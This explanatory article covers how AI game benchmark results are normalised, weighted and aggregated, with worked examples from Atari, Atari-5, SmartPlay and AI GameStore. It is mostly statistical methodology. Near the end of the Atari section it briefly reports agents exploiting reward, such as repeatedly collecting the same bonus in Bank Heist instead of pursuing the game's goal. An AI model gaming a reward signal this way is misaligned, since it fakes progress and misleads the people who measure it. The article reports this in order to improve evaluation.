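# Combining Game Benchmark Results into Capability Scores and One Aggregate Score

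## How game results become one number

An aggregate game score is a single number for how well an AI agent plays several different games. An agent is a program that chooses an action, observes the result and then chooses the next action. Today a large language model (LLM) usually makes these choices. Researchers test every model on the same fixed set of games, called a game suite. Many also state which abilities each game tests, such as planning or social reasoning, and then combine the results into one score that ranks the models. Turning a game result, such as a win at chess, into that score takes six steps, and each step requires someone to make a choice that the games don't determine.

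Researchers tested AI on games well before language models. *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a benchmark for finishing video games as fast as possible, lists Atari play from raw pixels, superhuman Go and StarCraft II among the field's most visible earlier results. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues for testing today's models on games because the alternatives have weaknesses. A fixed set of exam questions stops separating models once the best ones score near the top, and the questions can leak into training data. Human or machine judges can rate new material, but they have biases, such as preferring long answers. In a game, the rules determine the winner, and the opponents get stronger as models improve.

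A good chess result is weak evidence of poker ability. Chess players can see the whole board and rely on planning and search, while poker players have to estimate hidden cards, read an opponent and manage risk. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats strong play in one game and transfer to another as separate achievements. Researchers who want to make claims about general ability therefore need several games and a way to combine the results.

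### Why the raw results do not average

A raw metric is a game's result in its own units. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a rating for chess and chips won per 100 hands for poker. For Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles and lying, they use a statistical estimate that separates a model's skill from the luck of the role it drew. The raw metric for a speedrun is a time, and a lower time is better.

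The ranges differ as much as the units. For *SmartPlay* (2023), a suite of six games, three people who knew the environments well set a human baseline. They averaged 2,680 in the survival game Crafter, 45 in a slot-machine game, 43 in rock-paper-scissors, 3 in the Tower of Hanoi, and 1 each in Minecraft and two levels of a game called Messenger. Crafter accounts for 97% of the 2,774 total points, so a plain average would mostly reflect the Crafter score. An agent that matched the humans everywhere else but fell 4% short in Crafter would lose 107 points, more than the other six scores combined.

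### Six steps

People who rank countries by competitiveness or innovation also have to combine many measures into one number. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) has a checklist for doing this, which applies to games almost unchanged.

The first step is choosing the games, which affects the balance of the score even before weights are set. A suite of three board games and one negotiation game is already three-quarters board games. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) sensibly proposes that the games cover the intended range of abilities without clustering in one part of it. In practice, designers may just use whatever games are available. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) present their selection method in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* as a way to avoid this.

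Next, the designers pick a raw metric for each game, usually from several options. In *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025), the Tetris score is pieces dropped plus lines cleared, and the Candy Crush score is candies eliminated in 50 moves. The score for the number puzzle 2048 is ten times the base-2 logarithm of the total value of the tiles the player has merged. Doubling that total adds ten points, whether from 500 to 1,000 or from 5,000 to 10,000. The logarithm therefore builds in a judgement about how much late progress is worth, which few readers will look for in a raw metric.

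The third step links games to abilities. A capability dimension is a named ability that some of the games are supposed to test. The mapping is the rule for which games or metrics count towards each dimension, and how strongly. Mapping chess to planning seems reasonable. Poker could count towards reasoning under uncertainty, reading other players, or both, in which case one poker result may enter the total twice. Designers can draw up the mapping themselves or infer it from which results rise and fall together. They can also collect demand ratings, which are judges' scores for how much a game requires an ability; Game Arena uses expert ratings for six abilities. A capability profile lists the score on each dimension separately. Some suites skip this step and calculate the total directly from game results.

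Normalisation puts the raw metrics on a common scale. The usual method is min–max:

n_j = (x_j − min_j) / (max_j − min_j)

Here x_j is the model's raw result in game j, and min_j and max_j are the bounds, which become 0 and 1. For times and move counts, the designers first have to reverse the scale so that higher means better, as the European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* recommends. The method they use to reverse it affects the scores. *PuzzlePlex* (2025), a puzzle benchmark, divides the best result by the model's own when lower is better. If the best model needs 10 moves, one that needs 20 gets 0.5 and one that needs 40 gets 0.25. Reversed min–max scaling with bounds of 10 and 40 would give those two models 0.67 and 0.

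Benchmarks take their score bounds from different sources. Super Mario has natural bounds, and *Orak* (2025) scores the share of the distance from start to flag that Mario covers before dying. *GameWorld* (2026) measures progress from a task's starting score to a target set by the designers. For the Atari suite, the bounds are the scores from random play and human play. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) divides each score by a reference value. Only some of those values rest on a proof or an exact solution; others are estimates from a search or a cap on the score. When higher scores are better, *PuzzlePlex* uses the best model in the pool as the upper bound, so a new record lowers the other models' scores even though their results in the game are no worse.

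Designers then give each game or dimension j a nominal weight w_j, the number that multiplies it in the formula. The weights are usually positive and add up to 1. The OECD handbook calls all weights value judgements, including equal ones, whatever method produced them. If designers weight every game equally and four games test planning while one tests negotiation, planning gets four times the weight of negotiation.

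Nominal weights are also a poor guide to influence. A component's effective weight is how much it moves the final score or the ranking, and this depends on how far the models differ on it. The UK government's guidance note *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives the example of buying a family car. Safety matters a great deal, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it does not separate them. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give a numerical example in which a university dean averages indicators of publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. If the three are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 7/9 of the variance of the dean's index, and teaching and administration for 1/9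 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for these two, but its own definition gives 1/9.) Even with equal variances, correlation can make the indicators' influence unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications remain uncorrelated with both, the squared correlation with the index is 0.66 for each of the first two and 0.23 for publications. Similarly, two board games that the same models tend to win would have more influence on the average than a third, unrelated game.

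The last step is to combine. The standard rule is the weighted sum over all k components:

S = w_1 n_1 + w_2 n_2 + … + w_k n_k

A weighted mean with equal weights is the arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The geometric mean is the k-th root of the product of the k scores, so one very low score lowers the result sharply and a zero makes it zero. The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted, and it does not depend on how extreme the others are. The mean rank is the average of the model's ranks in each game, so it does not reflect how far apart the models' scores are.

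These averages differ mainly in compensation, which is how far a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. The OECD handbook compares a country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 to a country with four scores of 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Choosing an average therefore involves a non-statistical judgment about whether a model that excels at poker but cannot finish a chess game deserves the same score as one that is mediocre at every game.

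### A bound is also a weight

Normalisation and weighting look like separate decisions. In a weighted sum they are not. Put the min–max formula into the sum and raise the raw result in game j by one point, leaving everything else alone. The total goes up by

w_j / (max_j − min_j)

A game's weight and the width of its range determine how much each raw point adds to the final score. Paruolo and colleagues note that the ratio of two weights gives the rate at which one normalised variable substitutes for another. For raw results, that rate also depends on the widths of the ranges, so doubling the distance between a game's bounds halves what each raw point adds to the final score.

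In an invented example, model X scores 400 points in game A and wins 50% of its matches in game B. Model Y scores 300 points and wins 60%. The games have equal weight, and both minimums are 0. The maximum is 100% in game B but uncertain in game A.

| Maximum in game A | X in game A | Y in game A | X total | Y total | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | X |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | tie |
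| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.375 | Y |

Both models' game results are the same in every row. X is 100 points ahead in game A and 10 percentage points behind in game B. With a maximum of 500, X's lead in game A is worth 0.10 in the aggregate score and its deficit in game B is worth 0.05, so X ranks first. With a maximum of 2,000, the lead is worth only 0.025, so X ranks second. For any set of models, raising the maximum from 500 to 2,000 produces the same ranking as keeping it at 500 and changing the weights from 50–50 to 20–80. People would dispute that change in weights, but they might accept a new maximum as a technical detail.

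Changing the minimum has the same kind of effect as changing the maximum, because a game's range affects the order only through its width. If the minimum in game A rises from 0 to 200 while the maximum stays at 1,000, X goes from tied to ahead, 0.375 to 0.3625.

An error in a bound causes an error in the game's weight. *Learn2Play Bench* uses an estimate of 320 as the reference score for a game named CatNip. If the best possible score were actually 400, each CatNip point would count for 25% more than it should.

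A geometric mean avoids part of this problem. With both minimums at 0, X leads Y whatever the maximum in game A, because changing that maximum multiplies both models' results by the same factor. But the ranking still depends on the minimums, and raising the one in game B to 40% puts Y ahead at every maximum.

Weights are easier to test when they are stated openly. The UK guidance note compares four options on four criteria and includes a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the scores under other reasonable choices. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15%, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. With 20, 60, 10 and 10%, option C wins by 83 to 82.5. A designer can run the same check on the bounds, which is at least as urgent for game suites.

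### When models play each other

Results from head-to-head games can be combined without normalising scores. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player i a single strength γ_i and sets the chance that i beats j at γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j), so a player of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. The strengths are chosen to fit all the results as closely as possible. Elo, a scale from chess, expresses them as R_i = 400 × log10(γ_i), so a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. The method uses only wins, draws and losses, so it needs no score bounds but ignores the margin of victory. It also accounts for who played whom. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between two models, points per match are not comparable because the models met different opponents, and a Bradley–Terry ranking serves as a check. The method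 can also be applied to solo games. *PuzzlePlex* counts the model with the higher normalised score as the winner of an imaginary match. Somebody must still decide how much each game counts in a joint fit. The method also assumes that one strength per player is enough, a limit that Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge for their own leaderboard. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of strengths can reproduce the results.

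A reader can ask the same questions about any method of combining game results. Who decided which game counts towards which ability, and on what evidence? Do the bounds come from the rules of the game, a human player, the best model so far, or a guess? Who set the weights, and would a different but equally reasonable set change the order of the models? And what can't be seen from the final number, such as a game in which the top model scored zero?

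## Atari: scaling scores by random play and human play

The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, gave AI researchers their first large game suite. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connected an emulator of the console to a common programming interface, so one learning algorithm could play dozens of games without changes. The agent receives the screen, picks one of 18 joystick actions and gets any change in the game's score as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward, and Atari became the field's standard test. The algorithm usually starts afresh on every game, so an aggregate Atari score measures the learning algorithm rather than a single trained player.

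Bellemare and colleagues tuned their algorithms on five games and tested them on 50 more, which they drew at random from 123 candidates. This gave them 55 results per algorithm, each in a different unit. They tried several bounds for putting these results on one scale, but none worked in every case.

Dividing by the random-play score failed on Freeway, where random play earns almost nothing, so learning agents that scored 10 to 20 points got normalised scores in the thousands. The next method scaled scores by the range covered by 37 very simple agents, most of which held one joystick position nearly all the time. On Zaxxon, the best of these agents scored 2 points and a learning method named LSH scored 3,365, roughly 1,700 times the upper bound. That one result adds about 30 to LSH's average over 55 games, on a scale where 1 means matching the best simple agent, so Zaxxon alone made LSH look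 far better than its rivals. Using the best and worst scores of the competing algorithms as bounds kept every score between 0 and 1, but gave one method a perfect 1.0 on Venture, although no agent had come close to human performance on that game.

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which learned 49 Atari games from raw pixels in 2015, popularised the answer that stuck:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

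Scores are scaled with the min–max formula, so that random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1, or 100%. Agents can score outside this range, either below 0 or well above 1, such as 50 (5,000%).

### Boxing and Battle Zone

The distance between random and human play varies enormously from game to game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference scores, and *NASDAQ* (2026) has raw results for a new learning algorithm of that name and for an enhanced version of an older one, Rainbow. Together they give these figures for two games:

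| | Boxing | Battle Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.1 | 2,360 |
| Human reference | 12.1 | 37,187.5 |
| Gap | 12 | 34,827.5 |
| NASDAQ, raw score | 75 | 4,880 |
| NASDAQ, human-normalised | 6.24 | 0.07 |
| Rainbow, raw score | 28 | 12,422 |
| Rainbow, human-normalised | 2.33 | 0.29 |

In Boxing, NASDAQ's result is (75 − 0.1) / 12 = 6.24, more than six times the human level. In Battle Zone it is (4,880 − 2,360) / 34,827.5 = 0.07. NASDAQ's mean over the 26 games is 0.93, close to the human score of 1, but Boxing alone contributes 0.24 of that, about a quarter.

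The comparison with Rainbow is more lopsided. NASDAQ scores 47 points more in Boxing, which raises its mean by 0.15. In Battle Zone it scores 7,542 points less, leaving it with well under half of Rainbow's result, but this lowers its mean by only 0.008. The Boxing gain therefore counts 18 times as much as the Battle Zone loss. Boxing alone accounts for almost two-fifths of NASDAQ's lead in the mean (0.93 to 0.54). It has this much weight because the human beat random play by only 12 points, not because anyone decided it should.

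Double Dunk, a basketball game, is even worse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), random and human play differ by 1.6 points, and the agents' scaled scores range from −350% to 981%.

### Which human?

Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, which presents the DQN results, sets the 100% level at the score of a professional games tester. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of at most five minutes each. That score is a reasonable reference for a competent player who is new to the game, but it doesn't measure how well people can play.

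The scale depends heavily on whose score represents human play. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never touched an Atari 2600, and warned that they were not offering an accurate human benchmark. The beginner averaged 156 points in Seaquest, against 108 for random play. The usual human reference for Seaquest today is 42,055. Bellemare and colleagues' best learning agent scored 665, which is about 1,160% of human level on the beginner's scale and 1.4% on today's.

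Papers do not all use the same human reference scores. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) points out that the "average human" scores in common use differ from the professional tester's scores of 2015, yet *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* attributes the common scores to the professional. Boxing shows that the difference matters. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports Boxing scores of 1,707% for DQN and 2,257% for the newer Gorila agent. A Boxing match stops at 100 points, so no agent could exceed 833% with today's 12-point gap between random and human play. The human reference at the time must have been below 5 points.

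The choice of reference scores can also change whether an agent counts as better than human. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) uses the 2015 references, under which its agent's Double Dunk score of −15.6 normalizes to 96.8%, just below human level. With the references that Aitchison and colleagues list, the same score normalizes to 137%.

Scaled scores also depend on playing time. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) evaluated trained agents for up to 30 minutes per game, while the DQN evaluation had allowed five. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies and keeps scoring until time runs out, so the longer limit makes its score about six times higher. Unless the human plays under the same limit, the agent's percentage rises with no change in skill.

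### World records as the upper bound

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, objected that agents were being called superhuman for beating this reference. They replaced it with world records from the score-keeping site Twin Galaxies, which they found for 58 of 61 games. The record was 801,000 in Battle Zone. In Asteroids it was 10.5 million, compared with the usual human reference of 47,389.

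On the old scale, Rainbow had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%. With world records as the upper bound, the same published results had a median of 4.2% and a mean of 24.1%, and Rainbow beat the record in two games. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, which included randomly repeating some of its actions so that it could not memorise a sequence. The median fell to 2.6% and the mean to 17.1%. Their improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, reached a median of 3.1% with no practical time limit, which means that in half the games it covered about 3% or less of the distance from random play to the human world record.

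The new bounds lower scores by a different factor in each game. The gap between the bounds grows about eightfold in Boxing and 23-fold in Battle Zone, but by less than 50% in Private Eye, where the usual human reference was already close to the record. A raw point in Private Eye therefore gains influence relative to a raw point in almost any other game.

Toromanoff and colleagues also put the records on the old scale, where their median is 4,400% and their mean is 99,300%. Recalculating from the 54 games with complete numbers in their score table reproduces both figures and shows that Video Pinball alone makes up 85% of the mean. The record in that game is 89 million, while the table lists 15,721 for random play and 17,668 for the human, a gap of only 1,947. Aitchison and colleagues list the same human score but 0 for random play. Using that value would cut the mean from 99,300% to about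 23,800% and leave the median unchanged.

Scaling by human records is a problem because people set them over many hours, while agents usually get 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore let agents play for up to 100 hours. Some agents then never stopped scoring, so the researchers capped those games at 200% of the record when computing the mean. Under these rules, Rainbow-IQN has a mean of 30.9% and Rainbow has 24.5%. More than half of that difference comes from Asteroids, where Rainbow-IQN received the arbitrary 200% because it could play forever and Rainbow could not.

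Later agents scored higher. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) reports medians of just over 50% on the record scale for two of them, with each game's score capped at 200%.

### What the mean and the median leave out

When scores are uncapped, the mean favors agents with the most extreme results. DreamerV2 and M-IQN both scored above 50 in the game James Bond, which adds at least 0.9 to a mean over 55 games. An agent with that score could have a mean near human level even if it did no better than random play in every other game.

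The median avoids this, which is why Atari researchers came to prefer it, but it can hide very low scores. With 57 games, the median is the 29th score in order, and all 28 below it could drop to zero without changing it. The agent in *Agent57* (2020) was the first to beat the human reference on all 57 games. Aitchison and colleagues give its median as 1,976%, slightly below MuZero's 2,041%, even though MuZero stayed under the human reference in several games.

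### Interquartile mean and optimality gap

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, also criticized the median for being noisy. Training the same algorithm twice can produce quite different agents, and most papers trained only three to five times per game. To measure the effect, they trained five published algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games of Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, to learn a game. With some extra runs, the experiment took 18,200 training runs and at least 2,400 days of GPU time. They then repeatedly drew small random samples from the 100 runs to see what a paper with a typical budget might have reported.

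The medians varied so much that a paper would need roughly 50 to 100 runs per game to estimate one reliably. Detecting a 10% improvement took about 100 runs. Small samples also biased the median. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a competitor. This happens because the median depends on one or two games in the middle, so luck in those games does not average out.

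Their replacement is the interquartile mean (IQM). Pool the scores from all games and all runs, sort them, throw away the lowest and highest quarters and average the rest. With 26 games and five runs each, that leaves 65 of the 130 scores. They also recommend the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from human level:

optimality gap = average of max(0, 1 − score)

Any score of 1 or more counts as no shortfall, so extra points in Boxing cannot make up for a failure in Battle Zone. A smaller shortfall is better.

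Two invented agents show how much the choice matters. Each plays eight games, one run per game. Agent P scores 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 8.0, and agent Q scores 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

| | Mean | Median | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.34 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Better agent | P | P | Q | Q |

P fails completely at three games and still wins on both of the traditional measures.

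The IQM is also biased. It drops the worst quarter of an agent's results, so if an agent does very badly at six of 26 games, the IQM won't reflect how badly. Because it drops each agent's own best and worst results, two agents' IQMs may also cover different games. The optimality gap has the opposite bias, since it gives no credit for scores above the human reference, and it is subject to all the problems of choosing that reference. Agarwal and colleagues found that the order of some well-known algorithms depended on which measure they used, and they call the best choice an open question.

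Agarwal and colleagues recommend estimating uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. For each game, this method draws as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so some runs may repeat and others may be left out. It then recalculates the aggregate. After tens of thousands of repetitions, the reported interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. These intervals cover only random variation in training. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, to estimate what might have happened with a different suite, the intervals became much wider. Atari papers usually report the narrower intervals, which don't show whether the ranking would survive a different choice of games.

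Several published comparisons did not hold up:

- CURL had reported a higher median than an older algorithm, DER. But CURL's score was the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it came out far ahead, and under equal conditions DER was the better algorithm.
- Much of the reported advantage of SUNRISE over DER came from taking the best of eight settings separately for each game.
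- DER may also beat OTR, although the published medians had the opposite order.
- On the full Atari suite, M-IQN had claimed a better median than a version of Rainbow, and researchers regarded C51 as clearly better than DQN. In both cases the intervals overlapped heavily (for DQN, once it had a newer optimiser).

Procgen, a separate suite of 16 games, had similar problems. One algorithm was reported to improve on another, but its chance of doing better on a randomly chosen game was only 40–50%.

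I find the first two cases the most instructive, because no average could have fixed them.

### Five games instead of 57

Aitchison and colleagues estimate that training Rainbow once on all 57 games takes 13,680 GPU-hours, which cost between about $10,700 and $35,800 at the cloud prices of the time. They asked whether a few games could represent the rest.

"Atari-5: Distilling the Arcade Learning Environment down to Five Games" uses published results for 62 algorithms. It converts the scores to human-normalised percentages and takes logarithms, because the percentages still differ by orders of magnitude. For each of the roughly four million possible sets of five games, it fits a linear regression that predicts an algorithm's median over the full suite from its five scores. It then selects the set with the lowest error on algorithms left out of the fit. This set, called Atari-5, consists of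 Battle Zone (weight 0.382), Name This Game (0.311), Phoenix (0.124), Q\*bert (0.081) and Double Dunk (0.068).

Adding weighted logarithms amounts to a weighted geometric mean. Doubling a high score in Battle Zone raises the predicted median by about 30%, and doubling one in Double Dunk raises it by about 5%. These weights are no judgement of what matters in a game. Battle Zone has the largest because it helps most in predicting the median. (It is also the game in which Toromanoff and colleagues found that the emulator consistently froze when episodes had no time limit.)

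Atari-5 explains 98.4% of the variance in the log medians, with a typical error of about 10%. The single game Name This Game explains 86.4%, more than the 75.6% explained by the seven games of an early DQN paper together. But many of the improvements that papers report are smaller than 10%. For example, IQN has a true median of 237% and Rainbow 227%, but Atari-5 reverses their order by estimating 215% for IQN and 225% for Rainbow. Aitchison and colleagues also tested Atari-5 on the four algorithms in a paper outside their data. The estimates were off by 19% on average, all in the same direction, and one pair was in the wrong order. They sensibly advise comparing Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores.

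The 57 games amount to far fewer than 57 separate tests, because scores on different games are correlated. Atari-5 scores also explain 71.5% of the variance in log scores across all the individual games, and a ten-game version explains 80%. The most closely correlated pair is Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, both maze games with nearly the same rules.

The other 52 games are still needed. Atari-5 predicts poorly on games that require long exploration before any reward, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Most algorithms did no better than random play on these games, so they barely affected the median and were left out of a subset chosen to predict it. The full suite adds the most information on these games, and Aitchison and colleagues recommend reporting them separately.

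### Atari scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use Atari mainly to compare learning algorithms, especially on how much they learn from little play. Agarwal and colleagues' advice has largely become the norm. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human-normalised scores, the IQM and 95% intervals as best practice, and *From Observations to Events* (2026) reports the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) leads with the IQM because easy games such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull would inflate the mean. Its new algorithm has an IQM 34% above a scaled-up competitor's and wins on 19 of 26 games. Counting wins needs no human reference, and methods that treat each game as a voter extend this idea.

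Some researchers use Atari-5 to save money. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) runs its detailed experiments on 11 games: the five in Atari-5 and six that earlier researchers had used to study a flaw in DQN.

Even with better averages, a comparison between agents can depend on which part of training is counted. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports all four measures for its agent, Wayfarer, based on the last tenth of training. Averaging over all of training instead improves Wayfarer's standing against DreamerV3 on the mean and puts it level or ahead on every measure.

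The human reference scores have hardly changed in a decade, and researchers borrow scores for games that lack them. *ANO* (2026) takes its random and human scores for three games from an earlier paper. For Elevator Action, these are 0 for random play and 3,000 for a human. Toromanoff and colleagues measured random play in the same game at 4,387, perhaps because they allowed much longer episodes. On *ANO*'s scale, that random player would be at 146% of human level.

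Points may also not reflect what a person would call playing well. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) noted that agents can raise their score by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring a game's main goal. In Bank Heist, Toromanoff and colleagues saw an agent collect the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) therefore reports progress towards the goals in each game's manual alongside the human-normalised score.

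## SmartPlay and AI GameStore: people judge what each game tests

Atari scores show how well an agent plays Boxing or Battle Zone, but not which abilities it used. Designers of game suites for language models often want to report separate scores for abilities such as planning or memory, so they need to know which abilities each game requires. The most direct way to find out is to ask people who know the games.

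*SmartPlay* (2023) uses its designers' judgment to rate how much each of six games tests each of nine capabilities. In Bandits, the player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with hidden odds. In Messenger, the player reads a manual to work out which object is the message, which is the goal and which is an enemy. The Minecraft task is to find a given type of landscape. The other three games are the survival game Crafter, the Tower of Hanoi and rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. The table shows the ratings for six of the nine capabilities. Its last row shows the results of GPT-4-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-4, on a scale where the human baseline is 1.

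| | Bandits | Rock-paper-scissors | Hanoi | Messenger (level 2) | Crafter | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Planning | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Understanding the odds | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning from interactions | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error handling | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

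Most degrees depend on something countable. For planning, degree 1 means fewer than five steps, degree 2 means five or more, and degree 3 means several goals at once. For spatial reasoning, the degree is roughly the number of dimensions.

A model's capability score is the average of its game scores, weighted by these degrees:

capability score = sum of (degree × game score) / sum of degrees

GPT-4-0613's planning score is (1 × 1.00 + 1 × 0.91 + 3 × 0.83 + 2 × 0.93 + 3 × 0.26 + 1 × 0.61) / 11 = 0.70.

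Reasoning and planning have the same degree in all six games, so each model gets the same score for reasoning as for planning. *SmartPlay* reports that GPT-4-0613 is slightly worse than its predecessor "on planning and reasoning", and that Claude beats Bard on both. Each of these comparisons counts one result twice, unless the easiest level of Messenger, which has no degrees in the table, makes the two scores slightly different.

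The lowest degree causes a different problem. For error handling, degree 1 means "not required" but still carries a weight of 1. GPT-4-0613 scores 0.65 for error handling, and 44% of that comes from Bandits, rock-paper-scissors and Messenger, which don't require error handling. Without those three games, its score is 0.52. A model that played them perfectly and scored zero in the other three would still get 0.30. Starting the scale at 0 would fix this.

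Averaging also blurs the differences between games. GPT-4-0613's game scores range from 0.26 to 1.00, but its nine capability scores range only from 0.65 to 0.78. Its three lowest are error handling, learning from interactions and understanding long texts, the only three capabilities where Crafter has at least 30% of the weight. Its highest is understanding the odds, where Crafter has 15%. Much of the difference between its capability scores therefore comes from how heavily each one weights a single bad Crafter result.

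Messenger offers a rough test of the mapping. Level 1 mainly tests reading and generalisation, and level 2 adds reasoning and spatial reasoning. The human players scored 1 on both. Five of the eight models did better on level 2 despite its extra demands, so something that the mapping does not capture must make level 1 hard. Claude went from 0.44 to 0.60, and the older GPT-4 from 0.87 to 0.97.

The Minecraft results have a similar weakness. All eight models scored between 0.43 and 0.61, which *SmartPlay* attributes to the difficulty of 3D spatial reasoning. But Llama 2 13B tied with GPT-4-0613 at 0.61, though it trails by a wide margin in every other game. Perhaps an agent that wanders at random finds the right landscape about half the time. The published results don't include the random player needed to check this.

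### Three human players and a misprinted formula

Three people, including some of the paper's authors, provided the human baseline. Each played three rounds of Bandits and of rock-paper-scissors, five rounds of each Messenger level, and one round each of Hanoi, Crafter and Minecraft. The human Crafter score therefore comes from three games, while each model played ten.

The human score for Minecraft is 1 because all three human players found the landscape. But if each player had an 80% chance of finding it, all three would still succeed about half the time. If the true human rate were 0.8, GPT-4-0613's score would be 0.76 instead of 0.61.

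The appendix to *SmartPlay* prints this formula for the human-normalised score:

(human − raw) / (human − minimum)

The numerator in the printed formula is 0 at human level, so a model that matched the humans would score 0 and a model with the worst possible result would score 1. The reported scores are reversed. On level 1 of Messenger, the human score is 1, the minimum is −1 and GPT-4-0613 has a raw score of 0.8. The formula gives 0.2 / 2 = 0.10, but the paper reports 0.90. Vicuna-13b has the minimum raw score, for which the formula gives 1.00 but the paper reports 0.00.

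The intended formula is evidently the usual min–max formula, with raw − minimum as the numerator. For GPT-4-0613 this gives 1.8 / 2 = 0.90. With a minimum of −1 in Messenger and 0 elsewhere, it reproduces all 56 model scores in the paper, to within rounding. The error is therefore only in the printed formula, but anyone who implemented that formula from the appendix would reverse the ranking.

### Rating 100 games on seven abilities

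In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) apply human judgement to many more games. They collected popular games from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries and from Steam, a store for computer games. Language models wrote simplified versions of 100 of them, and people spent about half an hour correcting each one. All the games are played with only the keyboard.

The researchers rated how much each game demands of seven abilities: visual processing, spatial-temporal coordination (precise and well-timed movement), memory, planning, world-model learning (discovering hidden rules through play), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The scale runs from 0 to 5, so each rubric has six levels. This is the one for planning, in shortened form:

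| Rating | What the game requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only reactions; thinking ahead does not help | Whack-a-Mole |
| 1 | Thinking one step ahead | Avoiding a slow projectile |
| 2 | A simple sequence of two or three steps | Setting up a single jump in checkers |
| 3 | Simulating several steps and comparing a few outcomes | Water Sort, a puzzle about pouring coloured liquids between tubes |
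| 4 | Searching many branches, often with an opponent's replies | High-level chess or Go |
| 5 | Balancing several long-term goals under uncertainty | Grand strategy games |

In AI GameStore, an ability that a game does not need gets a 0, which avoids the weighting problem in *SmartPlay*. The ratings also do not depend on anyone's results, so researchers can add a game or a model without changing the existing ratings. Adding one can change a mapping inferred from correlations between scores. Game Arena's expert ratings follow a similar approach.

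Three of the authors rated every game independently, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final ratings. Ying and colleagues report the agreement before discussion as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Alpha was 0.81 overall and ranged from 0.56 to 0.84 for individual abilities. By a common rule of thumb, 0.80 is good and anything below about 0.67 is too low to rely on, so agreement was too low for at least one ability.

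The overall agreement figure may also make the ratings look more reliable than they are. If it pools all seven abilities, some of the agreement comes from easy judgments, such as that most of these games need some vision and hardly any memory. The three raters are colleagues who helped develop the project, so they could share the same mistaken idea of what a game requires, and outside raters would be a better test.

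### Two minutes of play

The human reference comes from 106 people, who each played ten different games for 120 seconds per game, so a game had about ten or eleven players on average. They could retry within the two minutes but never returned to a game later. This is a much better sample than three insiders, and it sets a lower standard because it measures how well people do in their first two minutes.

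Models also get 120 seconds of game time, but the game pauses while they generate each response. Each turn, a model receives screenshots and its own earlier notes, then outputs the keys to press in each 0.2-second slice of the next second of play. Many models needed at least 20 minutes to finish a two-minute game.

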